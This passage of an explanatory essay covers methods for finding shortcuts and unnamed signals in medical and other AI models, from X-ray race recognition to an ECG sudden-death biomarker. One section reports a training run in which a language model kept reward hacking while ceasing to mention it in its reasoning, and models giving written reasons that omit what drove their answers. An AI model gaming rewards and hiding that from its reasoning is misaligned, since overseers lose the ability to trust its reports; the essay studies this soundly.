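| Also similar scanner, department and other hospital details | 0.52 |

The last figure has a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model may have detected no fractures. Matching on age and sex, the most that the largest public datasets allow, would not have revealed this.

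The drop to 0.67 is harder to interpret. Body weight and recent falls are known risk factors for hip fracture and have nothing to do with how the hospital took the image, so a model that responds to them is detecting something real but already known. However, matching on symptoms also happened to equalise the odds of fracture on the two main scanners, and we cannot separate the two effects using the table.

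The added-value regression might not have raised suspicion, because adding the image to patient and hospital records increased the AUC for predicting fractures from 0.87 to 0.91. One possible reason for the increase is that the researchers filled gaps in the records with estimates, and an image that reveals which scanner was used can supply some of the missing details.

Matching can also provide evidence that a model does not rely on how the data were collected. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a hip fracture model that Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. That model used only images of emergency patients and zoomed in on the hip joint at much higher resolution. The result is reassuring, though the Adelaide records contained fewer details to match on. Matching can only account for recorded details, and Mount Sinai had not recorded which images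 had inverted colours.

### Removing parts of the image

Another test, which requires no records of how staff took the images, is to check whether a model can diagnose lung disease from a chest X-ray with the lungs blacked out. If it can, it must be using something other than the lungs. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to 93,203 chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. Some models were trained on full images, and others on images with either the lungs or everything except the lungs blacked out.

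A model trained on X-rays with a whole rectangle around the lungs blacked out still predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view reached 0.60. For all five conditions in the study, models trained on full images did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. A radiology resident who read a sample of the images without lungs found two of the 35 cases, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible.

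The area outside the lungs can also contain medical information, so these results need some care. Fluid can collect just beyond the edge of the mask, and in some images the model responded to a pacemaker when predicting an enlarged heart. A model trained on full images may also fail on "lungs only" images simply because its training data included nothing like a blacked-out picture. On X-rays from another hospital, models trained on images without the lungs scored between 0.51 and 0.63, while those trained on lungs alone did little better, scoring between 0.51 and 0.67.

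Removal also misses any shortcut inside the region that doctors care about. Sourget and colleagues ran the same experiment on retinal photographs, where doctors diagnose glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, partly from the proportions of the optic disc. AUC was 0.78 with only the disc visible and close to chance without it, which suggested that the model used no shortcut. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images alone, the AUC rose to 1.0. The model was apparently responding to the size of the disc, which varies between populations and is not by itself a sign of glaucoma.

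Some newer methods edit the image instead of blacking it out. They alter one feature, such as a device or a sign of disease, and measure how much the prediction changes. The program *RoentMod*, for example, does this with chest X-rays. Editing keeps the picture realistic, but someone has to choose which feature to edit, so it works best for shortcuts that people already suspect.

### Predicting what the image should not show

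Researchers can also train a model to predict something that the input should not reveal. If the model succeeds, the data must contain indirect clues to the answer, and a model built for practical use might rely on the same clues.

In 2024, Hill and colleagues used more than 25,000 knee X-rays (*AI Thought Knee X-rays Show if You Drink Beer*, Food Manufacturing) to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes the accuracy for beans as moderate, but any accuracy above chance is odd when the only input is an X-ray of a knee. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, from the researchers' own institution, Dartmouth Health, says such models use clues such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. If diets differ between sites, a model can predict diet by recognising the site. A model could also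 learn the year the X-ray was taken. The team had little success removing these clues, because when they blocked one, the model picked up another that it had previously ignored. In a separate paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) identify a potential shortcut of this kind in predicting patients' outcomes from X-rays.

The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which also supplied the data for the knee pain network. Pain, unlike eating beans, plausibly has visible causes in a knee, so the bean result does not show that the pain network took a shortcut. But it is a reason to also check whether the network still predicts pain better than radiologists' grades do among patients from the same site, X-rayed on the same equipment.

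This test depends on choosing the right outcome. Avoiding beer may be associated with sex, age or body weight, which a knee X-ray could really show, so a successful prediction does not always mean the data were collected carelessly. Nor does a failed prediction show that the data are sound. In the invented hospital, the scanner mark predicts death but would probably not predict diet. The most informative comparison is with an outcome that involves the same patients and machines but should not involve the supposed mechanism, as when researchers check whether a sign of fatal heart rhythms also predicts deaths from other causes.

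### Race in X-rays

Race recognition is the most closely studied case of a signal that people cannot see, and the signal has persisted through almost all of these tests. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White). On chest X-rays from hospitals not used in training, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99. Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from such images. An early version, *Reading Race* (2021), warned that if a model used race to misclassify every Black patient, radiologists working from the same images would not be able to tell.

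The researchers tested the obvious explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the recorded diseases reached 0.61 at most. Combining age, sex, disease and body build gave 0.65, while the images gave more than 0.95. Black patients have denser bones on average, but clipping the brightest pixels, where bone appears, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. However, a model trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached an AUC of only 0.75. Disease may therefore contribute more than the recorded labels suggest, although balancing a dataset can leave fewer images to train on, which could also lower the AUC.

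The team degraded the images in several ways but concluded that they could not isolate any feature responsible for the networks' performance. Networks still did better than chance on images of four by four pixels, and in most cases a ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. Performance also remained high when the team filtered out the broad shapes, leaving only fine texture, until the radiologists among them could not tell that the picture was an X-ray.

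Gichoya and colleagues argued that the models were unlikely to depend on local quirks of imaging, because they worked across hospitals. They also presumed that two of their hospitals X-rayed patients the same way regardless of race. But if many hospitals share a difference in practice, as with chest drains, a model that relies on it would still pass external validation.

William Lotter found evidence of such differences in 2024. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026), he found that technical settings, including the view, contribute substantially to the recognition of race. Lotter also reported that correcting for these settings reduced underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of models to miss disease more often in some groups than in others.

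How the X-rays were taken and processed could explain why the signal seems to be everywhere in the image. Exposure and image processing affect every part of a picture, so a small patch would carry nearly as much information as the whole. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) investigated whether the signal lies in the shades of grey rather than the anatomy. They could predict race to some extent from the number of pixels of each shade, without knowing where those pixels were.

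In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that predicted race from X-rays with about 75% accuracy. They took the X-rays it classified most confidently as coming from White or Asian patients and had a system of language and vision models describe how the two sets differed. Most of the differences concerned either devices and procedures, such as the position of implanted ports and breathing tubes, or how often the lungs appeared normal. The researchers conclude that factors other than biology largely drive the recognition of race.

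That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Two sets of images can differ in ways the classifier didn't use to separate them. The system's top description was correct for only 47% of the test pairs with known answers. It can also only describe differences that have names, so it could not have found the fine texture that remained after Gichoya's filtering.

A model that can learn to predict race when trained to do so may make little use of race when trained to diagnose disease. Sutariya and Petersen trained a diagnostic model, froze its internal features and tried to predict race from them. The AUC was 0.64 at the original hospital and 0.62 at another, far below the results for networks trained to predict race. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC at the outside hospital to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis. Cropping did not clearly make the diagnoses fairer,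 because the average gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups shrank from 0.078 to 0.068 at the outside hospital but grew from 0.033 to 0.035 at the original one.

AUC can also hide disparities that matter to patients. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 299 chest X-ray models at two hospitals and found no significant racial difference in AUC for any of them. But the false-positive rate, the share of people without a condition whom the model flags, differed significantly by race in 259 models at one hospital and 140 at the other. This can happen when a model ranks patients equally well within each group but gives one group higher scores overall, so more healthy people in that group cross a shared threshold. Pretraining on racially balanced data did not reduce the gap, which had a median of about 10 percentage points, compared with 9 for models pretrained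 on unbalanced data.

Problems like these can spread because many developers now build on the same pretrained models. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts, therefore examines a model's embeddings, the internal numbers the model computes from each image, before developers adapt it to a particular task.

Nobody has yet explained the whole racial signal. Acquisition settings account for part of it, but networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital still recognised race. The rest might come from a real difference between bodies, further traces of how staff treat different patients, or many weak clues of both kinds. For a hospital deciding whether to use a diagnostic model, measuring error rates by group at the intended threshold is more useful than waiting for a full explanation.

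### Patterns that are real but mean nothing to people

A pattern can also be a real property of the images and predict well on new ones, yet match no feature that people would recognise. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued for this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Researchers already knew that a change too small for people to see could make a model classify a picture of a dog as a cat. Ilyas's team proposed that the change alters patterns that really do distinguish cats from dogs, whereas many had regarded the error as a malfunction.

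Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let f(x) be a number computed from the image x. The feature f is useful if it tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true when an opponent makes the most damaging small change δ to each image:

E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. To show that such features exist, the team altered photographs imperceptibly so that a model misclassified them, then relabelled each one with the model's wrong answer, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, the new training set looked like thousands of mislabelled pictures. Yet a new model trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63% of unaltered test photographs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten categories. The invisible patterns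 must therefore also occur in ordinary pictures.

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), Brandon Carter and colleagues found a related effect they called overinterpretation. Models trained on a standard set of small photographs still made confident predictions after the researchers masked 95% of each image, leaving scattered pixels that meant nothing to people. These pixels were valid statistical evidence within that set, so an ordinary test on held-back photographs from the same set could not reveal the problem.

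Both experiments used everyday photographs, so they do not show how often medical models depend on such patterns. They do suggest that people's inability to understand a pattern is not evidence that it is false. They also suggest a risk that matching would miss, because a non-robust pattern may be unrelated to which patients went to which machine. Such a pattern could predict disease at several hospitals and then disappear when one of them changes its image compression. Researchers can test for this by adding noise to the images, recompressing them or changing their resolution, and checking whether the predictions hold.

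The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) that some of these patterns may be artefacts, produced by the interaction between the model and the data, and that it could still be a mistake to discard them. Lens flare is an artefact of a camera and not an object in the scene, but someone who understands how lenses produce it can use it to work out where the sun was. Nobody yet has a comparable theory of when the patterns in neural networks will appear and what they indicate. Without one, an unintelligible pattern may still be worth investigating, but its accuracy on one set of images is a poor guide to how it will behave on another.

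## Turning an unnamed signal into a statement people can test

A signal that survives these checks is still only a score, which people find hard to reason about. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) argues that people can apply a finding to new situations only when they understand it. If researchers know only that judges tend to jail defendants with high model scores, they can infer nothing about other courts or decisions. Once they know that skin colour affects who goes to jail, they can ask whether it also affects whom the police arrest, and whether the effect is weaker at night, when skin colour is harder to see. Naming the signal also helps them list confounders that might explain the pattern.

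Researchers have tried to name such signals by marking parts of the input, showing people altered inputs, breaking a network's internal numbers into simpler pieces, and asking a language model. Each method yields a guess that needs its own test.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect a model's prediction. For a model m and an image x, a program calculates the gradient ∇m(x), which is how much the prediction would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and colours in the pixels with the largest gradients. A map for a model that distinguishes cats from dogs might highlight the whiskers. But it would not show whether longer whiskers make the model more or less likely to predict "cat", so people could not state a rule from it.

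Saliency maps help even less when the pattern is spread over the whole image. Ludwig and Mullainathan showed this with age, a factor everyone can already name. They trained a model to estimate age from photographs of faces. Because age affects nearly every part of a face, the model's saliency map highlighted almost everything.

The grey squares in the retinal study had a similar weakness. They led Dieck's team to the area around the optic disc, but the team still had to guess what mattered there. A map is better at exposing a shortcut that always appears in the same place, such as the metal token in the corner of an X-ray, because the location then largely identifies the shortcut.

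### Faces that differ in predicted risk

Ludwig and Mullainathan's method relies on people comparing pictures. They applied it to pretrial hearings in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another offence. Judges jailed about 23% of defendants.

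The researchers trained one model to predict the judges' decisions from the charge, criminal record, age and sex, and another to predict them from only the pixels of the mug shot. On 9,604 cases that neither model had trained on, the two together reached an AUC of 0.780 and the mug-shot model alone reached 0.625. Chance is 0.5, so the mug-shot model alone achieved 45% of the two models' combined improvement over chance (0.125 of 0.280). By R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a regression explains, the figure was 27% (0.03 of 0.11).

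The claim that the face accounts for up to half of the predictable variation is based on these figures. Most of the variation was not predictable, since all the predictors together explained only 11% of it and the photograph about 3%. Even so, detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarters of defendants with the highest and lowest mug-shot scores, compared with 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent offences.

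The model was trained to predict what judges do, not who reoffends. Ludwig and Mullainathan say they are not reviving phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the head. The model emulates experts, so it can reveal a factor that judges respond to but don't mention. A court that used the model's score to decide whom to jail would only automate that response.

Judges might still have a good reason to respond to faces if faces were a sign of risk. Detention rose by 0.61 percentage points for each extra point of predicted rearrest risk, and by 0.70 points for each extra point of mug-shot score. If judges used the face only as a sign of risk, then by a rough calculation each point of mug-shot score would have to correspond to 0.70/0.61, or about 1.14, points of rearrest risk. Among released defendants, it corresponded to only 0.61 points.

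Nobody can observe what the jailed defendants would have done if released, but the relationship would have to be nearly five times as strong among them to make up the difference. The researchers tentatively conclude that judges err. The calculation is not decisive, because police decide whom to rearrest and may also respond to faces.

The researchers then tested whether the model had merely rediscovered something known. Paid participants rated the mug shots for skin tone and for four impressions that psychologists had already studied: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. Others saw pairs of defendants matched on sex, race and age and guessed which one the judge had jailed. They were right 51.4% of the time, even with feedback and a bonus for each correct answer. When the researchers added these ratings and guesses to the regression, along with age, sex and race, the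 coefficient on the model's score fell only from 0.70 to 0.62. Demographics and the four impressions gave an AUC of 0.586 without the score and 0.633 with it.

To find out what the model was responding to, the researchers needed pairs of faces that were alike in everything except predicted detention. Changing the pixels along the gradient does not work, because the result stops looking like a face. They therefore trained a generative adversarial network, which consists of two competing models. One produces synthetic mug shots and the other tries to tell them from real ones, until the synthetic ones become realistic. A program can then start from one synthetic face and move step by step through similar ones towards a higher predicted risk. In one example, the prediction rose from 13% to 41%. (Researchers have used a similar kind of morphing on heart tracings, as the next section describes.)

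Ludwig and Mullainathan recruited outsiders to interpret the pairs of faces, to avoid projecting their own ideas onto them. They first tried the procedure on age. Participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

In each of 50 pairs of faces, 54 participants guessed which had the higher predicted risk of detention, and they learned the answer after each guess. They began close to chance and reached 67% correct after 30 pairs. When asked what differed, nearly 40% described how well groomed the person was. The researchers then retrained the model on pairs of defendants matched on grooming and skin tone, so that it had to rely on something else, and made new faces. This time about 22% of the comments described a wider, rounder or heavier face.

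### Checking the names on real faces

So far, these names described synthetic pictures. The researchers asked other people to rate real mug shots for each trait on a nine-point scale, and compared the ratings with the model's predictions and the judges' decisions. When the grooming rating was one standard deviation higher, the predicted detention rate was 1.7 percentage points lower and the actual rate was 2.0 points lower. For heavy-facedness, the rates were 2.2 and 2.8 points lower. The main findings were similar in 19,009 further cases, which the researchers had left untouched until a journal accepted the paper.

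However, the named features account for little of what the model uses. The table shows how much of the variation in the mug-shot model's predictions a regression explains as the researchers add variables.

| Variables in the regression | Share of variation in predictions explained |
|---|---|
| Sex | 19.5% |
| Also age, race and skin tone | 20.4% |
| Also the four impressions from psychology | 22.0% |
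| Also people's guesses | 22.3% |
| Also "well-groomed" | 23.6% |
| Also "heavy-faced" | 27.3% |

The two new names raised the share of variation explained by 5 percentage points, more than any known factor except sex, but almost three quarters of the variation remains unexplained. Some of the remainder may be noise that has nothing to do with judges. Comparing the names with the judges' actual decisions avoids this problem, but the two names together still have an R² of only 0.006, less than a fifth of the 0.033 for the model's score. The researchers could repeat the procedure to look for a third and fourth name, though they do not know how many times it would work.

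They also questioned 15 staff of a public defender's office and a legal aid society. When asked how judges decide, the staff mentioned nothing about appearance except race. After looking at mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. Yet their guesses about 360 cases were about as informative as the model's score, with an R² of 0.0165 against 0.0166. Combining the two gave 0.0338, close to the sum, so the staff and the model were apparently using different information. Matching an expert's accuracy therefore does not show that a model relies on the same factors.

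These associations do not show that grooming causes a judge to release someone, though they remained after accounting for ratings of apparent drug problems, mental illness and poverty. In a further experiment, participants played the judge and saw faces randomly altered to look more or less groomed or heavy. They were more likely to jail the less groomed and less heavy-faced defendants. Random alteration rules out confounding in this experiment, but the participants were not real judges. The researchers say a field experiment would be needed to settle the matter, and suggest changing defendants' grooming before their hearings as one possibility.

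They also acknowledge that the method cannot produce a concept that people do not already have, because people supply the names. It suits factors that nobody has noticed but that ordinary words describe. It also cannot reveal a trait that never varies in the generator's synthetic faces, since that trait cannot differ between the faces in a pair.

### Splitting a network's internal numbers into features

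Another group of methods examines the numbers that a network calculates between its input and its answer. Each number rarely corresponds to just one pattern. Networks seem to store more patterns than they have numbers by giving each pattern its own direction, which is called superposition. With two internal numbers, for example, three patterns could have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An input containing only the second pattern, at strength 2, would produce the numbers (−1, 1.74). Both numbers are needed to identify the pattern, and they are enough as long as few patterns occur at once.

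A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to recover such directions. As *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) sets out, it approximates a list x of n internal numbers as

x ≈ x₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here d₁ to d_M are directions, with M much larger than n, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i is active, which is never negative. Training penalises reconstruction errors and keeps the number of active features small, so the program has to describe each input with a few features out of thousands. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* compares the features to tags on a text. The features come without labels, so researchers have to look at the inputs that activate each one most strongly and work out what those inputs have in common.

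The interpretability company Goodfire used this method on Pleiades, a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood. Pleiades belongs to the company Prima Mente and had learned from a very large set of human DNA sequences and the chemical marks on them. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and Prima Mente had trained a classifier to recognise Alzheimer's from Pleiades's internal numbers for these fragments. The samples came from 81 people in Oxford, about half of whom had the disease.

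Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, reports that nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and that all nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. The team found them by training a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades's last layer and using gradients to measure how much each feature affected the diagnosis. They had expected methylation, a type of chemical mark that earlier studies had linked to Alzheimer's. Cancer researchers already used fragment length, but nobody had studied it systematically in Alzheimer's. The factor therefore already had a name, and analyzing the network suggested that it was also relevant to Alzheimer's.

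Goodfire then tested the named signal, fragment length, by building a simple model without Pleiades. The team calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. They kept the 11 of these 2,478 measurements that were useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training data, and combined them in a regression. They built similar models from methylation and from estimates of which cells the DNA came from, and tested all the models on 25 people from a separate study.

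| Features in the simple model | AUC on 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cells of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

This is sounder than only inspecting the network, because the simple model could have failed. But with so few people, the result is only a hint. The interval for fragment length runs from slightly better than guessing to nearly perfect and overlaps widely with the interval for methylation, so the test does not show that length is the better predictor. The fragment-based classifier did not detect Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), which is some evidence that it does more than separate ill people from healthy ones.

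Goodfire warns that its analysis identifies what drives the model's predictions, which could be either the biology of the disease or an artefact of data collection. Fragment length could easily be an artefact, because white blood cells that break open in the tube release long pieces of DNA, so a delay before processing can change the lengths in a sample. The team matched patients and controls closely on age and sex, but this kind of matching left the shortcut undetected in the hip-fracture study. Now that the factor has a name, other laboratories can measure it directly and compare patients with controls whose blood was collected and stored in the same way.

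Sparse autoencoders also have problems. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose showing that two autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, so a feature that appears in one run may be partly a product of that run. It also cites a study by David Chanin and colleagues of "absorption", in which a feature with an apparently clear meaning fails to activate on some inputs where it should, because a more specific feature covers them. The first feature's name is then wrong for those inputs.

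A series of disappointing results has led some researchers to doubt that the method is useful. Peng, Movva and colleagues reply in *Position* that it may be poor at detecting or controlling concepts people already know, but good at discovering ones they do not. This distinction is reasonable because a discovered feature only has to suggest a hypothesis. Even an unstable feature can suggest a true hypothesis, provided that someone tests it separately.

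### Finding names in text

With text, researchers can automate the naming as well. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) starts with a collection of texts and an outcome for each, such as headlines and how many readers clicked on them. A standard program turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers, and a sparse autoencoder turns these into features. A regression that sets most of its weights to zero then picks the features that best predict the outcome. For each chosen feature, a language model reads texts that activate it and texts that do not, and describes the difference in a phrase.

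The phrases are easy to check. For instance, headlines that mention surprise or shock attracted more clicks, and those that directly ask the reader a question attracted fewer. Across three datasets (headlines, speeches in Congress and restaurant reviews), 45 of the 60 hypotheses significantly predicted the outcome, compared with 24 for the best competing method.

Movva and colleagues also worked out how much a name can lose compared with the feature it describes. Let Z be 1 when the feature is active and Ẑ be 1 when the named concept is present in the text. For an outcome Y between 0 and 1, they measure the predictive power of the feature as

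S(Z) = | E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] |

and define S(Ẑ) in the same way for the name. They then prove that

S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ

where

δ = (1 − min(recall, precision)) / min(P(Ẑ = 0), P(Z = 0))

Recall is how often the concept is present when the feature is active, and precision is how often the feature is active when the concept is present.

Suppose a feature is active in 10% of headlines, and readers click on those headlines 30 percentage points more often than on others. If recall and precision are both 95%, δ is 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06, and click rates for headlines with and without the named concept must differ by at least 24 points. If recall is 80% and precision 90%, δ is about 0.22, and the guaranteed difference falls to 8 points. With recall below about 73%, there is no guarantee. A name that fits fairly well can therefore predict clicks much worse than the feature it describes, so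 researchers have to measure its predictive power separately.

The method finds associations, which may only reflect something else about the texts. For example, headlines about crime might both mention shock more often and attract more clicks. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step so that researchers can list known factors, such as the topic, and look for features that predict the outcome after accounting for them. This is a small change, because the selection step can use any statistical model. Like the added-value regression, the revised method can adjust only for recorded factors.

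### Teaching a pattern without naming it

The chess study by Schut and colleagues uses examples instead of names. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) had already found that many of the program's internal patterns correspond to concepts chess players use. The difficulty for Schut and colleagues was excluding these patterns and finding the rest.

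In the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the researchers look for a list of weights v for each concept, with one weight for each internal number in a layer of the network. The weighted sum of these numbers must be higher along the plan AlphaZero chose than along a plan it considered and rejected. Of the lists that meet this condition, they choose the one with the smallest total of absolute weights, ‖v‖₁, which tends to make most weights zero and so removes irrelevant information.

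To test whether each concept could be taught, they then trained another AI agent, which did not know the concept, on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concepts that improved the agent's play. They showed the grandmasters only the concepts that passed both this test and the comparison with human games.

In one of the example positions, most players would capture a piece on the side of the board where they are already attacking. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side. A grandmaster can understand this plan after seeing it. The researchers observe that the new concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. They suggest that people learn early which ideas belong to which positions and then overlook the exceptions, and that AlphaZero doesn't overlook them because it never studied human games.

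This approach comes closest to handling a pattern that no word describes, but it produces a skill instead of a statement, so it can only be tested by whether people do better on new examples. Chess suits it well because the program is much stronger than any person, so its choice is a good guide to the right answer. A doctor who learned from a medical model's examples could just as easily learn a shortcut, and neither the doctor nor a colleague could say what to check. Such training would have to be judged by patients' later outcomes at hospitals other than the one that supplied the examples.

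### Asking a language model for its reasons

An image classifier produces only a score, but a language model that reads medical notes or loan applications can also write out reasons for its answer. It generates these reasons in the same way as any other text, and they can be plausible without describing what determined the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this by arranging the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct choice was always option A. Models became more likely to choose A on the next question. Their written reasoning gave other grounds for the choice and did not mention the pattern.

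Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing it as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

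Anyone who had judged the model by its reasoning would have concluded that it was hacking less. The penalty probably caused the change, because the mentions stayed roughly constant in a similar run that Google set up so that the penalty could not affect the reasoning. The result shows that pressure to give acceptable reasons can make those reasons less informative. A lender or hospital that trained a model to avoid mentioning race, for example, might get a model that still responded to race without mentioning it. The run was not part of any released model, and it does not show how often models in ordinary use leave out their reasons.

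A written reason can still be a useful hypothesis. Movva and colleagues have a language model propose a description, then use data to test whether the description predicts anything. The same approach works for a model's account of its own decision. If the model writes that it rejected a loan application because of unstable income, the lender can edit only the income history and run the application again. If the decision changes, income mattered. If it doesn't, either the reason was false or something else in the application was enough for a rejection. The lender can look for that other factor by editing details the model never mentioned, such as the applicant's address.

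## A worked case: a heart-tracing sign of sudden cardiac death

In *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning* (*Nature*, June 2026), Obermeyer, Schubert, Ross, Mullainathan and Lingman trained one model to predict sudden death from heart tracings, then used a second to show what the first was responding to. They found a sign that cardiologists had not described and that other researchers can measure, but it accounts for only a small part of the first model's performance.

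### Who needs a defibrillator

Sudden cardiac death often begins with ventricular tachycardia or ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers beat too fast or quiver. An implanted defibrillator detects such a rhythm and shocks the heart back to a normal one. Doctors decide who needs one mainly by using ultrasound to measure the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left lower chamber that the heart pumps out with each beat. The fraction is usually 55 to 70%, according to Code & Cure's *How Deep Learning Finds Hidden Clues In A Standard EKG*, a podcast by a physician and an AI researcher. Most people who receive a defibrillator have a fraction below 30 to 35%.

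Relying on this measure leads to mistakes in both directions. Obermeyer and Gossen write in *The reinvention of medicine with AI* that about two thirds of implanted defibrillators never fire. About 300,000 people in the United States die suddenly each year, many of whom had a normal ultrasound or none at all. *Obermeyer Written Testimony* (2025), submitted to the US House of Representatives, argues that debating whether doctors implant too many defibrillators or too few is pointless because they do both.

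Jang (2026), in the Korean newspaper *Herald Business*, retells a case from the study. A 75-year-old Swedish woman went to hospital with dizziness and an irregular heartbeat, but her ultrasound and arteries looked normal. Her doctors booked her for a defibrillator, and she died before the appointment. When the researchers later ran the model on a routine tracing from four months earlier, it rated her high risk. Her doctors had also recognised the danger, but the model could have alerted them sooner.

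The tracing was an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A standard ECG lasts about ten seconds and consists of 12 waveforms called leads, each showing the same heartbeats from a different angle.

### Training the model and locking away the data

The team collected all 441,614 ECGs recorded in the Swedish region of Halland between 2010 and 2016 and linked them to death certificates, so the model learned from outcomes rather than cardiologists' readings. The model was a standard type of neural network with 64 layers. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*, that the data mattered and that there was nothing interesting about the network.

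Sudden death followed only about 0.5% of the recordings within a year, so the network had few examples to learn from. The team therefore trained it on three tasks at once. It predicted sudden death among all patients, distinguished sudden deaths from other deaths among patients who died within a year, and estimated ejection fraction for patients who had had an ultrasound. The second task discourages the network from relying on signs of general ill health, which would not distinguish sudden deaths from others.

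Before training, the researchers randomly divided the patients into three groups. They trained the model on 30% of the patients, tested it on another 30% and left the remaining 40% untouched. The reviewers for *Nature* saw results from the second group. Obermeyer explained in the study's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' reports and the team's replies, that the team planned to retrain the model on the 60% already in use, freeze it, and only then test it on the remaining 40%. This keeps the final test data from influencing the model.

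The draft and published figures therefore come from different models and patients. The published figures are from Patient Care's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026).

| Measure | Reviewed draft | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| ECGs in the Swedish test | 89,414 | 119,541 |
| AUC for sudden cardiac death | 0.837 | 0.872 |
| Share of the sample flagged by the model | 1.8% | 2.2% |
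| Sudden deaths per year among those flagged | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Sudden deaths per year among those with a low ejection fraction | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| Flagged group without a known low ejection fraction | 81% | 86.1% |

Performance rose slightly on the locked data, perhaps because the final model had twice as much training data.

The last row includes people who had never had an ultrasound. In the draft sample, 78% of recordings came from patients with no recorded ejection fraction, and they made up about two thirds of the flagged recordings that the ultrasound measure had "missed". Part of the model's advantage is therefore that ECGs are more common than ultrasounds. A stricter comparison uses only people whose measured ejection fraction was normal. In the published results, 6.4% of those the model flagged died suddenly each year, still more than the 4.6% among people with a low ejection fraction.

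A rate of 7.0% also means that 93 of every 100 flagged people did not die suddenly within the year. In the draft, the flagged group contained only 20.4% of all sudden deaths, little more than the 18.1% that a low ejection fraction identified. Doctors also could not safely use the draft model to withhold defibrillators from people who currently qualify, because among patients with a low ejection fraction, it flagged only 40.5% of those who went on to die suddenly.

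### Three definitions of the outcome

The team also tested the model in the United States and Taiwan without retraining it, but neither dataset recorded the outcome the way the Swedish one did. The American data, 251,858 ECGs from a health system in San Diego, showed whether doctors had recorded ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation. The published AUC for these rhythms was 0.822. Among the 2.2% of ECGs with the highest predicted risk, 29.1% were followed by such a rhythm within a year, compared with 3.8% overall. The 29.1% is not comparable with the Swedish 7.0%, because these rhythms can stop on their own and many patients survive them.

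The Taiwanese data came from a hospital's registry of cardiac arrests, for which investigators had examined the cause of each case. The model had an AUC of 0.767 for distinguishing people who later had an arrest caused by a faulty rhythm from other emergency patients. The test was small, since only about 67 of the 4,107 ECGs in the draft came before such an arrest.

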